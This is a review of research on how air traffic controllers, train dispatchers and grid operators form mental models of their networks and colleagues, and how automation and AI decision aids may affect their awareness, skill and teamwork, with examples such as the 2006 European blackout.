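Air traffic controllers say that they have "the picture" when they know what the traffic is doing and where it is going. Researchers use the term in different ways. Mogford treats the picture as situation awareness, supported by a more lasting mental model. Rantanen (1994), in *The Role of Dynamic Memory in Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, calls the picture a mental model and includes in it the rules and the airspace structure as well as the current traffic. Mackendrick, Atkinson and Kirwan, in *Understanding controller picture within ATM environment*, note that controllers consider the picture necessary for the job, but that nobody fully understands what it is. Mogford's usage is more helpful here because it separates situation awareness from the mental model.

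Mogford tested whether trainees with a better picture became better controllers. He studied 37 students at Transport Canada's training institute in Ontario. About 20 minutes into a simulated exercise, when each student was handling eight aircraft, he froze it and asked them to turn away from their screens and mark what they remembered on a map. On average, they recalled 86% of positions, 82% of headings, 73% of altitudes, 55% of aircraft identifiers and 53% of speeds.

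He then compared their recall with their average score in three final simulator exams marked by instructors. Students who remembered more headings and altitudes tended to score higher. Those two measures, together with a statistical correction based on recall of speed, accounted for 38% of the variation in exam scores. Recall of speed alone was unrelated to the scores.

Mogford suggests that this reflects the order in which a controller checks whether two aircraft are in conflict:

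1. Are they at the same altitude?
2. Are their headings converging?
3. Do their positions suggest that they will meet?
4. Do their speeds mean that they will get there at the same time?

If the answer to the first question is no, the controller can skip the rest. A trainee who understands this can concentrate on altitude and heading, and look up the speed only for the few pairs of aircraft for which the earlier answers are yes. On this account, the lasting mental model determines what goes into the picture.

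This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The final analysis covered only 34 students and selected its predictors from seven measures, so some of the result may be due to chance. The marking was also generous, since an altitude counted as correct if it was within 1,000 feet, a standard vertical separation between aircraft. Position may have failed to predict exam scores because nearly everyone remembered it, or because Mogford had to discard about a third of the position data after faulty measurements. He measured situation awareness, not the mental model beneath it, and doubted that anyone would find a practical way to measure the model.

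Later researchers tried to describe the controller's thinking more precisely. *Modelling cognitive processes of experienced air traffic controllers* (Niessen, Eyferth and Bierwagen, 1999) proposed a model in which a mental representation of the traffic helps the controller anticipate what will happen and coordinate several events at once. *A model of the air traffic controller's picture* (Niessen and Eyferth, 2001) described a computer version, which researchers could use to explore how future automation might affect controllers. *A model of air traffic controllers' conflict detection and conflict resolution* (Niessen, Eyferth and Spaeth, 2003) outlined an experiment on how experienced controllers detect conflicts. A program that finds the same conflicts as a controller may still find them in a different way.

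Familiar patterns probably explain much of what experienced controllers can do. In a 1963 laboratory experiment that Rantanen describes, people tracking unrelated letters, shapes and animal names made mistakes even when they had to keep track of only two or three changing things. In contrast, a controller knows the usual routes through a sector and adapts a few standard traffic flows to the weather and the mix of aircraft. The controller therefore already expects most new information and can absorb it with little effort.

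### Training, practice and feedback

Garland and Hopkin (1994), in *Controlling Automation in Future Air Traffic Control*, describe how such knowledge becomes a skill. Trainees learn facts and apply them slowly, one at a time. With practice, they combine the facts into procedures and eventually carry out many of these automatically. A trainee grid operator might begin by working out where the power goes when a coupler opens, and after enough cases might see the answer immediately. Marot and colleagues point out that novices can also miss new information because they concentrate so hard on making sense of a problem.

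Operators do much of their learning on the job. The train dispatchers that Roth and colleagues studied had learned mainly by working alongside experienced colleagues. Dispatchers are often too busy to explain their decisions as they make them, so trainees have to guess the reasons. The centres had simulators but used them mostly to teach people how to route trains on the computer. The researchers recommended using them for harder situations, such as derailments and failed switches. On the power grid, learning a different system can take an operator months of manual study, according to Marot and colleagues, because an operator who knows how grids work in general still has to learn how a particular one behaves.

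It seems obvious that controlling a network teaches you more about it than watching it does. Rantanen reports a possible reason from the psychologist Neville Moray, who noticed that air traffic controllers could keep track of far more than people in laboratory experiments. Controllers give the instructions that change an aircraft's height or heading, so they partly create the information they have to remember.

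A 1997 report for the Federal Aviation Administration complicates this explanation. Researchers varied how much control controllers working as instructors exercised, measured by the number of actions and communications. This made little difference to how well they remembered flight data, and their memory for aircraft positions was excellent. However, they were experts who had spent years building their mental models. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that exercising more control in a session improves an expert's memory of that session's traffic. It is much weaker evidence on whether a trainee could have acquired the expert's knowledge of the sector by watching.

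Practice also needs feedback, and the three jobs provide very different amounts of it. A controller who misjudges a turn can see the result within minutes. A dispatcher who expects a freight train to take 25 minutes soon finds out if it takes 35. A grid operator who prevents a possible overload usually does not find out whether the prediction was right, because the line whose failure would have caused the overload keeps working. The operator in the three-line example could reduce the transfer to 220 MW every day for years without ever seeing two lines share the load of three. For these rare but important cases, operators have to learn from simulations and accounts of past failures, so the quality of their mental models is limited by the quality of those sources.

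### How the model goes out of date

A correct mental model can become wrong when the network changes. Suppose one of the three identical lines is out for maintenance. The remaining two carry 200 MW, or 100 MW each, which is within their limits. An operator who remembers that 220 MW is safe on this route will see no problem. But if one of them fails, the other has to carry all 200 MW. With two lines in service, the safe transfer is only 110 MW.

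To keep track of such changes, dispatchers in Boston kept a clipboard of temporary speed limits, track closures and handwritten tips, with the newest on top, and read through it at the start of a shift. This works only if they remember what they read. Roth and colleagues describe a dispatcher whose mental model of the station was sound but whose situation awareness failed. He forgot that a train had an extra locomotive that day and sent it to its usual platform. The train was too long, and its end blocked the way out for two other tracks.

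Slow changes may be harder to spot because operators receive no single notice of them. At the time of the study, Amtrak was preparing to introduce high-speed trains in the Boston area. One dispatcher said that a freight train needed about 25 minutes to cross part of his territory and that he could often find a gap that long. He expected those gaps to close when the faster trains arrived. A dispatcher who kept using the old rule of thumb would then delay passenger trains, even though the track and the freight trains had not changed.

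Renewable generation is changing the grid in a similar way. Suppose an operator has learned over many winters that a line is busiest at six in the evening. After several large solar parks open nearby, the line may be busiest at noon in May, with power flowing in the opposite direction. Marot and colleagues warn that the grid's behaviour can now shift even within a year, and that familiar remedies may stop working. SRI's project poster *Cognitive Performance of Control Room Operators* (2022) also lists new situations to which operators' experience does not apply, and includes extreme weather and cyber-threats among the pressures on operators. Neither source gives a measurement of how far operators' mental models had fallen behind the changing grid.

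Experience can make the problem worse. Garland and Hopkin suggest that errors in what people have learned to see are very hard to correct. For instance, a controller who has read a three-digit number as an altitude may find it difficult to recognise that it is a speed. They also expect abilities to fade slowly without practice, which matters most for rare events. During the Boston rainstorm, the dispatcher knew that he didn't know the speed limit for trains on flooded track, and he had time to find out, so he checked the rulebook and consulted the assistant chief.

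## What automation and AI advice do to the model of the network

Operators maintain their mental model of the network by using it, and software changes how often they have to. A tool that calculates flows or recommends a plan can show an operator a problem she would have missed. It can also leave her watching a screen instead of working through problems herself, and after some years she may no longer be able to solve them alone. Better information helps from the first day, while awareness can fall within a single session of monitoring and skill fades over months or years. An afternoon-long experiment can measure the first two effects but not the loss of skill.

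### How each effect works

In the example of three lines carrying 240 MW, a program can warn that the failure of one would overload the other two. An operator who had overlooked this can then reduce the transfer in time. Her situation awareness has improved, but her mental model may not have changed, because she received the answer without working it out. If she predicts the flows herself before seeing the program's result, and compares the two in many cases, she may learn the rule behind the warnings and so improve her mental model.

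Awareness falls for a different reason. An operator who controls the transfer herself has to check the loadings, choose an action, predict its effect and see whether the prediction was right. Each step updates her picture of the network, but she can skip them all if software controls the transfer. If a faulty measurement then makes the software miss an overload, she first has to find out what state the network is in. She is out of the loop, meaning that she has been monitoring automation and is slow to notice or solve a problem it misses. Her knowledge of the network may be intact, and after a few minutes with the displays she may perform as well as ever.

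Skill decay weakens operators' knowledge of the network. Suppose five operators share 100 congestion problems a year, or 20 each. If software takes over the 90 easiest, each operator is left with two hard problems a year. They lose the routine cases that used to prepare them for difficult ones. New recruits may never acquire the skill.

Researchers often discuss lost awareness and lost skill together. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, for example, uses "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" for both. The difference matters in a control room because operators can regain awareness by looking carefully at the screens, but they can regain skill only through practice.

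### Telling the effects apart in a trial

Comparing people with different histories of using a tool can separate some of these effects. The statistics paper *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines several such comparisons. Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that we give grid operators 100 simulated overloads and count how many they relieve.

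| Operators' history with the tool | Overloads relieved |
|---|---|
| never had it | 80 |
| using it for the first time | 88 |
| using it after a year of use | 85 |
| working without it after a year of use | 72 |

The immediate effect is the benefit of first use:

88 − 80 = +8.

The habituation effect is the change that comes from getting used to the tool:

85 − 88 = −3.

Together they give the overall effect of a year with the tool, +5. What Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect compares operators who have lost the tool after long use with operators who never had it:

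72 − 80 = −8.

A trial that only compared operators with and without the tool after a year would show the benefit of five overloads but not the loss of eight, which would appear only when the tool failed.

These quantities don't match the three effects exactly. Habituation can be good, such as when operators learn which recommendations to reject. The skilling effect also mixes lost skill with lost awareness if the researcher switches the tool off mid-case. To isolate skill, the researcher should start a fresh case and give operators time to study it.

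Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. They propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. They compare this design with the usual ones mathematically and in computer simulations, but do not test it on operators in the paper.

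### What monitoring does to awareness

Most of the evidence on being out of the loop comes from short experiments. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. They varied how much control participants kept, and then the expert system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control participants had kept, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was "most likely responsible" for this loss.

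Their abstract also lists loss of skill as a possible cause of poor takeovers, but we can learn little about that from an experiment of this kind, because the participants had not spent years relying on the expert system. Navigation is also much simpler to understand than a power grid, and the experiment measured situation awareness, not the mental model behind it.

To find out which part of the work matters most, Endsley and Kaber divided a simulated control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people did the task with these jobs split between person and computer in different ways. In normal conditions, performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but people who no longer carried them out themselves recovered less well when the automation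 failed. When the computer selected the option, people had less workload and better awareness, but overall performance was only slightly better.

This result is a reason not to treat advice as a mild form of full automation. A grid operator who uses GridOptions still chooses a plan and carries out the switching, so she keeps the part of the job whose loss harmed recovery most in this experiment. But performance was worse when people and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone, and a tool that operators can steer would involve that kind of collaboration.

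A more realistic test used working air traffic controllers. In the 1990s, planners proposed Free Flight, under which pilots would keep their own aircraft apart and controllers would mostly watch. Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*, compared this monitoring role with active control in a simulator. Active controllers had to find conflicts and give instructions to resolve them, while monitoring controllers only had to click a button when they found one. Everyone worked in both roles, with moderate traffic (11 aircraft on average) and dense traffic (17). Both roles used the same traffic patterns, but with different call signs, routes and sector boundaries so that controllers would not recognise them.

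The abstract gives 18 participants. The detailed figures below are from *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a set of notes on the paper. The notes are unsigned and give only 14 participants, so the figures should be treated with some caution.

On average, active controllers reported a conflict 251 seconds in advance and monitoring controllers 197 seconds in advance. Almost all of this difference arose in dense traffic, where monitoring controllers reported conflicts nearly two minutes later than active controllers. There was no such delay in moderate traffic. Controllers missed 65% of conflicts in dense traffic and 15% in moderate traffic, but the share missed did not differ significantly between the two roles.

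The effect on memory was weak. Controllers recalled 17% of altitudes after active control and 6% after monitoring, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and their role made no difference to how well they remembered positions. This broadly agrees with the earlier finding for the Federal Aviation Administration that exercising more control did little for experts' memory of flight data. Perhaps the controller's picture depends more on how soon she notices that two aircraft will meet than on how much she can recall.

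Part of the delay may be unrelated to awareness. Controllers who have to resolve a conflict have more reason to look for it early than those who only click a button, because early action leaves them more options. The controllers were also new to airspace without fixed routes, so they could not rely on familiar traffic patterns as they normally do.

*Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control* (1999) measured situation awareness more directly in another simulation. Controllers learned a fictional sector in four 40-minute practice sessions and then worked four half-hour scenarios. Their awareness was lower when they monitored traffic than when they controlled it, and it fell further as the traffic became more demanding. Monitoring felt like less work to them, but they did not notice that their awareness had dropped. Their eye movements could also have misled an observer,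 because they scanned the screen in a less structured way when they were controlling, even though they knew more about the traffic then.

### When the aid misses a conflict

Working with a decision aid differs from monitoring pilots. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman reported two further experiments in which experienced, fully qualified controllers used software that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the software was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it, but when it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than controllers working manually.

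The likely explanation is that controllers spent less effort checking aircraft that the software had not flagged. They were experienced and the simulation was short, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to find a conflict. The result is good evidence of reduced attention, but it provides little evidence about whether an aid damages the lasting model of traffic and airspace. It also depends heavily on one event, and a different missed conflict might have been easier or harder to spot.

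An aid can make controllers worse at finding the conflicts it misses and still make them better overall. Suppose controllers working alone detect 90% of conflicts in time. With an aid that flags 95 of every 100 conflicts, they act on all 95 but find only half of the other five:

95 + 2.5 = 97.5%.

Controllers now detect more conflicts in total, even though they detect only 50% of unflagged ones, down from 90%. With these invented rates, they would do better without the aid only if it flagged fewer than 80% of conflicts. But this comparison treats every conflict as equally serious. If the aid tends to miss fast-developing conflicts, the 2.5% that controllers now miss could be more dangerous than the 10% they missed before.

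### Does more automation always make failures harder to handle?

These experiments suggest that more automation generally improves routine work but makes people less able to cope when the automation fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this trade-off in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* by combining the results of 18 experiments. They ranked each system by its degree of automation. They divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over later stages or does more within a stage.

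Routine performance improved as the degree of automation rose, but awareness and performance after a failure tended to decline. This harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. For a grid operator, the important boundary would therefore be between a program that predicts an overload and one that recommends a remedy. GridOptions recommends remedies, but it leaves the operator to compare many plans, which is more work than accepting or rejecting a single recommendation.

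In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that they did not find this trade-off in realistic plant simulations. Their disagreement with the earlier research is partly about method. In a reply to the automation researcher David Kaber, they accept that the meta-analysis used reasonable criteria to select its 18 studies, but doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex plant. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, because a complex system's behaviour emerges from the interaction of its parts. They think researchers should start with realistic work and derive design principles from what they find.

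The conflicting results have several possible explanations, and more than one may be right. Participants in a laboratory experiment often learn an artificial system shortly before the test. They have little knowledge to fall back on when the automation fails, whereas plant operators have spent years learning how their plant behaves. But inexperience cannot explain everything, because the controllers whose aid missed a conflict in 2005 were experienced.

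Realistic control rooms also give operators other ways to notice a failure, including alarms, written procedures and several people looking at the same process, so a crew can recover even if one member has lost track. An experiment with one person and one aid removes most of this help. Laboratory automation also typically fails at the task the researcher is scoring, while a failure in a plant may affect only a small part of what the crew has to do.

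"More automation" is also hard to define in a plant. If software takes over one procedure, the crew still does hundreds of other things by hand, so its overall involvement may barely change. Finally, realistic simulations are expensive and usually include few crews, so a study can easily miss a real effect. Failing to find the trade-off is therefore weaker evidence than showing that it is too small to matter.

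Each side of this dispute is probably right about some control-room jobs. A tactical controller who has a minute or two to notice a conflict that the software missed works under conditions much like those in the laboratory experiments. A grid operator who reviews tomorrow's plans in the evening has time to check them, so poor awareness at any one moment need not lead to a poor decision. Neither the meta-analysis nor the plant simulations can show what happens to that operator's knowledge after several years.

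### Dutch traffic controllers and automated trains

*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes seven days of rail simulation in Utrecht with working controllers (13 traffic controllers and six network controllers) and seven train drivers. Traffic controllers set routes and manage incidents in their own area, while network controllers oversee several areas and replan or cancel trains. The simulated line ran from Hoofddorp to Weesp, past Schiphol Airport.

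The researchers compared today's trains with trains that drive themselves under a driver's supervision. In one scenario, trains ran between six and ten minutes late and delayed others. In the other, after ten quiet minutes, police held a train at Schiphol and a switch broke elsewhere. After each session, participants rated their workload from 1 to 7.

| Role and scenario | Today's trains | Automated trains |
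|---|---|---|
| traffic controllers, delays | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| network controllers, delays | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| traffic controllers, disruption | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| network controllers, disruption | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Workload was significantly higher with automated trains in the delay scenario, but the difference in the disruption scenario could have been due to chance. Participants did the scenarios with today's trains in the morning and repeated them with automated trains in the afternoon. They said that knowing the scenarios made the afternoon easier, which should have lowered their workload, but simulator bugs, tiredness and unfamiliar software may have raised it. Only five of the 13 traffic controllers, and none of the network controllers, already knew the area.

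The extra work seems to have come mainly from a mismatch between the software and how Dutch controllers think about delays. At present, a traffic controller deals with a late train locally by changing when its route is set, and leaves the planned passenger times alone. An automated train follows its planned times, so a network controller has to change the plan itself. A controller can therefore understand the track perfectly and still be wrong about what will change a train's behaviour.

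Automation also changes what controllers need to know. The Boston dispatchers of the 1990s learned which drivers were good at making up time. If automated trains make up time predictably and report more accurate arrival times, controllers no longer need this knowledge. They still need to know where the plan is wrong. The Dutch controllers mentioned a train planned at 100 km/h whose rolling stock could only do 80, and bridges that do not always stay open equally long. They wondered how automated trains would handle these cases.

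To assess what they call mental model development, Dressler and colleagues asked participants two questions about whether they were used to the area and the timetable. After the two afternoon sessions, traffic controllers' answers averaged 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5, and network controllers' averaged 3.3 both times. These ratings measure how familiar participants felt with the area and timetable, not how well they could predict what would happen. The researchers also left out all performance data because of technical problems.

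The study provides evidence about automation in railway control rooms but not about AI advice, because the traffic management software neither detected conflicts nor suggested solutions. Participants said they needed more decision support and did not consider the present version of the software acceptable for operational use.

*Best practices report from mainline capacity assessment* (Aoun, Sehic and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate technical demonstration, from the same European rail programme, of software that does detect conflicts. In one case, two trains would have run too close together, so the software added a timing point to one train's path and the train adjusted its speed. In another, near Schiphol, the software could not find a solution and passed the conflict to the traffic controller's screen. Assigning one train to a different arrival track resolved it.

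If controllers worked like this every day, they would see fewer simple conflicts and deal mostly with those the software could not resolve. Their workload might fall while the average difficulty of their cases rose. But the demonstration tested the software, so whether controllers would become worse at judging conflicts is still unknown.

### Skill loss over months and years

The best-known evidence on lasting skill loss comes from pilots. Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising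 a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

If mental skills fade faster than manual ones, grid operators may have more to lose than pilots, because almost all of their work is mental. Opening a coupler takes little manual skill, but the operator has to know which one to open and where the power will go.

There are also reasons to be careful with the comparison. Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began to use automation, so the study could not measure how much skill each had lost. Some pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. An autopilot flies the aircraft for hours, while a tool such as GridOptions gives advice that the operator has to examine. The link with mind-wandering suggests that this could affect how much skill operators lose, because an operator who questions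 the advice still practises some of the reasoning.

The evidence from railways covers only expected effects. In the Dutch simulation, drivers named skill degradation, boredom and reduced attention as risks of automated trains. Dressler and colleagues also include a desk analysis of the driver's job on Sweden's Iron Ore Line, which lists deskilling among the likely effects, but they say experts or field observations still need to confirm it. Both sources describe effects on drivers' skills. The traffic controllers in the simulation worked with automated trains for a single afternoon, which is too short for their skills to decay.

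None of the studies described here followed air traffic controllers, train dispatchers or grid operators through months of using a decision-support tool and then tested them without it. The evidence from air traffic control comes from simulator sessions, which show that controllers' awareness can be lower during monitoring, but not that their lasting knowledge of a sector deteriorates. The research on train dispatchers describes in detail what they know but does not compare that knowledge before and after AI support. TenneT's tests of GridOptions did not check whether its operators could still find a good switching plan by themselves.

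It is therefore too early to say whether AI advice erodes these operators' model of the network or is harmless. Skill decay is plausible because the tools remove practice. How fast it happens could depend on how often the tools are unavailable, whether operators predict the answer before they see it, and whether their roles leave them enough difficult work.

A control room could test how the tool affects operators' understanding of the network without running a large trial. Before introducing the tool, it would ask each operator to solve a set of simulated cases by hand, explain their choices and predict the resulting flows. It would repeat the test every few months with new cases of similar difficulty and the tool switched off. If some operators started using the tool later than others, comparing their results would help separate its effect from that of changes in the network or in training.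 With a group as small as TenneT's eight senior operators, only a large decline would stand out from ordinary variation. Germany has a larger group of dispatchers, and DB InfraGO's rollout of the assistant is due to continue into 2027, but the baseline has to come from dispatchers who have not yet started using it.

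## The model of human colleagues

An operator can understand the network perfectly and still have a plan fail because of what someone else does. Suppose a grid operator wants to send more power over one line tomorrow while another is out for repair. The repair crew knows whether the work will finish on time. The neighbouring control room may take one of its own lines out of service that morning, which would make the planned route unavailable. The operator therefore has to know who has information that isn't on the screens, who will act and when, and which options each decision leaves everyone else.

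Some of what an operator knows about colleagues stays true for years, such as which company sets the equipment at the far end of a line, while other knowledge is out of date within minutes, such as whether the controller at the next desk is too busy to talk. Only the lasting knowledge belongs to the mental model, but the operator uses it to work out what to ask about and whom to ask.

### The grid disturbance of 4 November 2006

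A failure in northern Germany, which did not involve AI, shows what happens when neighbouring operators know too little about each other. According to the *Final Report* by UCTE, the association of grid operators in continental Europe, E.ON Netz planned to switch off the double 380 kV line between Conneforde and Diele from 01:00 to 05:00 on 5 November. E.ON Netz ran part of the German grid and had prepared the outage with its neighbours, RWE and TenneT.

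A timeline from EPRG (2024), an energy policy research group at Cambridge, shows how this preparation lost its value. On 3 November a shipyard asked for the outage to start three hours earlier. E.ON provisionally agreed, but the congestion forecast sent to all the grid operators was not updated. E.ON did not tell RWE and TenneT about the new time until 19:00 on the evening of the outage, too late for anyone to change the planned power exchanges. At 21:30 E.ON judged the outage secure without doing an N-1 calculation. RWE calculated the effect on its own area and found the loading heavy but secure. E.ON switched off the line at 21:38, and warnings of high flows arrived within minutes.

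The critical line ran from Landesbergen, in E.ON's grid, to Wehrendorf, in RWE's. Protection devices at each end of a line disconnect it automatically if the current gets too high. On this line the devices at the two ends had different settings, and according to EPRG, E.ON's dispatchers did not know that.

Such a line disconnects at the lower of its two settings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that E.ON's device disconnects the line at 100 units of current and RWE's at 90. A current of 95 will then disconnect it. An operator who knows only the setting of 100 can read the current correctly and still believe the line can carry more.

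According to an encyclopedia account, doc.surf's *2006 European blackout*, RWE told E.ON at 21:41 that the line was still under its limit of 1,795 amperes. A dispatcher could take this figure as a warning only if she knew that it applied to RWE's end of the line and what would happen if the current exceeded it. Shortly after 22:00 the flow increased. E.ON's dispatchers changed the switching to relieve the line, but this raised the flow further and the line disconnected. Other lines then disconnected too, the European grid split into three areas, and more than 15 million households lost power.

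The disturbance was only partly a failure of the model of colleagues. UCTE names insufficient coordination and a grid that no longer met the N-1 rule as the two main causes. *Panne d'électricité du 4 novembre 2006*, by the French energy regulator CRE, traces the blackout to a breach of operating security rules in E.ON's area. A proper N-1 calculation would probably have stopped the outage, because later analysis showed that the grid was not secure. The protection setting that E.ON's dispatchers lacked is also a fact about the network, so their model of the network had a gap too. But RWE knew the setting, and a dispatcher who realised that the neighbour's settings might differ could have asked for it. What the dispatchers believed that evening is an inference, because UCTE's investigators relied on information from the grid operators and did no audit of their own.

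During the recovery, people also acted without knowing what others were doing. Some distribution companies, which run the local grids, began to reconnect customers without knowing the state of the European grid, which made it harder for the transmission operators to restore normal conditions in a controlled way. The transmission operators made several failed attempts to rejoin the three areas while they could see only part of the grid. UCTE notes that joint simulator training with neighbours was not yet common, so dispatchers had little chance to learn how their counterparts would respond.

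### How operators learn about each other

Colleagues who share a room can model each other more easily. In *Collaboration and control*, Heath and Luff (1992) studied the tacit practices by which staff in London Underground line control rooms kept each other informed while doing different jobs. The staff followed the trains on a large diagram of the line and watched the platforms on closed-circuit television.

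AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, a summary of an earlier paper on the same control rooms, describes one such case, in which a controller was on the phone and had not reacted to a crisis on the line. The information assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor to attract the controller's attention. The assistant knew that the controller had missed something, a fact no display showed. Both could see the diagram, so the assistant had no new information about the trains to pass on.

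Overheard talk helps in the same way. If a controller tells a driver to skip a station, an assistant within earshot can start preparing the passenger announcement before anyone asks. These exchanges are easy to destroy by accident because nobody designs them and no procedure describes them. Heath and Luff suggested that some new technology fails because it takes too little account of how people ordinarily work.

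At a change of shift, the person leaving has to pass on what the next person had no chance to overhear. The Boston dispatchers whom Roth and colleagues observed used their clipboard for this. Such a list works well for facts about the track, but less well for promises and intentions. For example, the outgoing dispatcher may have told a maintenance foreman he can have the track at ten, or may plan to hold a freight train until the express has passed. The incoming dispatcher will probably learn these things only by talking to her.

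Operators also have to judge people outside the room, as the Boston dispatcher did when he counted on a foreman to clear the track quickly. They reach many of these people by radio, and anyone tuned to the same frequency can hear an instruction to someone else and anticipate its effects. But radio contact is often brief. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) contrasts the passing relationship between a controller and an aircraft with the more lasting one between controllers who share a sector and a shift. A controller has years to learn how the colleague at the next desk works, but so little time to learn about a particular pilot that she depends on standard procedures.

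### What UK controllers know about their watch

Two short papers on UK air traffic control, *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025) and *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), give the most recent account of this learning. The researchers observed work in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions averaging an hour with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. The research is part of Project Bluebird, but the controllers used their existing tools and no AI agent was involved.

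Controllers in the UK work in a "watch", a group that follows the same repeating shift pattern. When an aircraft is about to leave one sector for another, the two controllers agree on the heading and height at which it will cross. They call this agreement a coordination. If one promises to deliver an aircraft at 32,000 feet, the other arranges her traffic around that promise, so controllers regard a failure to keep it as bad controlling.

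How much controllers say depends on whom they are working with. With an experienced colleague whose style they know, they may coordinate implicitly and use shortcuts that move aircraft through the sector faster and with less fuel. With someone unfamiliar or newly qualified, they state their intentions explicitly and work more cautiously and formally. They can work safely with someone they know nothing else about because they trust the training that every controller has passed. Controllers also track how busy their colleagues are and wait until the other person is free to collaborate.

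Watches develop their own habits. One controller said that watches differ in how they read information and use equipment and airspace. Members also swap tips about their tools, including when to double-check them, so controllers learn about the software partly from colleagues.

Procter and Rouncefield studied trust, which is not the same as a mental model. A controller could trust a friend on her watch and still misjudge what he will do. Their observations are good evidence that controllers adapt to particular people, but do not establish that controllers predict familiar colleagues more accurately, because nobody asked the controllers for predictions and checked them.

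### Evidence on shared mental models

In research on teams, "shared mental models" means similar knowledge that team members hold about their work and each other. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of this research, the original theory divided this knowledge into four parts: the task, the equipment, what teammates are like, and how the team works together. The last two correspond roughly to the model of colleagues. According to the theory, people with similar models can predict each other's needs and so coordinate better.

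Similar models are not always right. If RWE's dispatchers had also believed that both ends of the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line had the same setting, the two companies would have agreed, but the line would still have disconnected. Researchers therefore measure both similarity, by comparing colleagues' answers with each other, and accuracy, by comparing those answers with the correct ones.

Team members also do not all need to know the same things. A grid operator does not need to know how to repair a circuit breaker but must know who does. Researchers call this division of knowledge, combined with awareness of who knows what, a transactive memory system. The closest match to an operator's model of colleagues may be inter-positional accuracy, which tests people on the knowledge that other roles in the team require. The review cites work by Nancy Cooke and colleagues in which this accuracy often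 rose as teams gained experience, and performance rose with it.

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of what it calls team cognition, which includes both shared mental models and transactive memory. The table gives the correlations between team cognition and team performance, corrected for measurement error. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

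| Type of knowledge | All performance measures | Objective measures only |
|---|---|---|
| team cognition overall | .38 | .31 |
| similar or accurate knowledge | .32 | .26 |
| who knows what | .44 | .42 |

The overall figure of .38 has a 90% confidence interval of .33 to .43. Squaring it gives

0.38² ≈ 0.14,

so differences in team cognition go with about 14% of the variation in performance. The relationship is weaker for objective measures, such as a simulation score, than for ratings by supervisors or the team. One likely reason is that raters who see a team coordinating smoothly give it better marks for that alone. Team cognition also added something to other explanations. Cohesion and teamwork behaviour together accounted for 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%.

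Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, nearly doubled the number of studies and found broadly the same results, except that the ranking reversed, with shared knowledge now more strongly related to performance than knowing who knows what. Designing a control room around either ranking would be unwise.

These are correlations, and part of the relationship may run the other way, since teams that do well may stay together longer and learn more about each other. The 65 studies included sports, military and management teams, whose work differs from operating a grid. But NLR's *Teamwork in air traffic management*, a summary from the Dutch aerospace laboratory, similarly reports that teams of controllers with more similar and accurate models shared more relevant information and outperformed other teams. It also warns that when a system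 fails, people who all judge the situation alike may coordinate well but find it harder to adapt.

A later meta-analysis of 107 studies, *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), found that this knowledge was most strongly related to performance in teams that had little other support, such as good leadership, structure or technology. Colleagues in one room can rely on a supervisor and shared displays. Dispatchers at two companies who know each other only by telephone have much less support, so their models of each other may matter more.

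### How AI advice could weaken the model

Almost everything researchers say about how AI will affect operators' mental models of their colleagues is a prediction. Procter and Rouncefield, for instance, warn that designers must consider how AI agents will affect teamwork and mutual adaptation within a watch, but their evidence is about how controllers work today.

If software replaces conversations between operators, they may come to know less about each other. Suppose a grid operator rings the neighbouring control room each evening to ask how much power it expects to send across the border. A shared forecast could give her the number faster and more accurately, but on the call she might also learn that a repair is running late or that the person on duty is new. After a year without calls, she would know less about the people in that control room, even if she knew as much as before about the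 flows.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Grote and Kozlowski (2023), in *Teamwork doesn't just happen*, cite a correlation of .42 between information sharing and team performance. That figure compares teams that share more with teams that share less, so it doesn't show what happens when a program takes over part of the sharing. The 2022 review describes an experiment with people and virtual agents in which speech mattered more for knowledge of the team, and non-verbal communication for knowledge of the task. If the same applies in control rooms, cutting out talk would damage the model of colleagues most. However, the participants rated the quality of their own shared models, which is weak evidence that the models were accurate.

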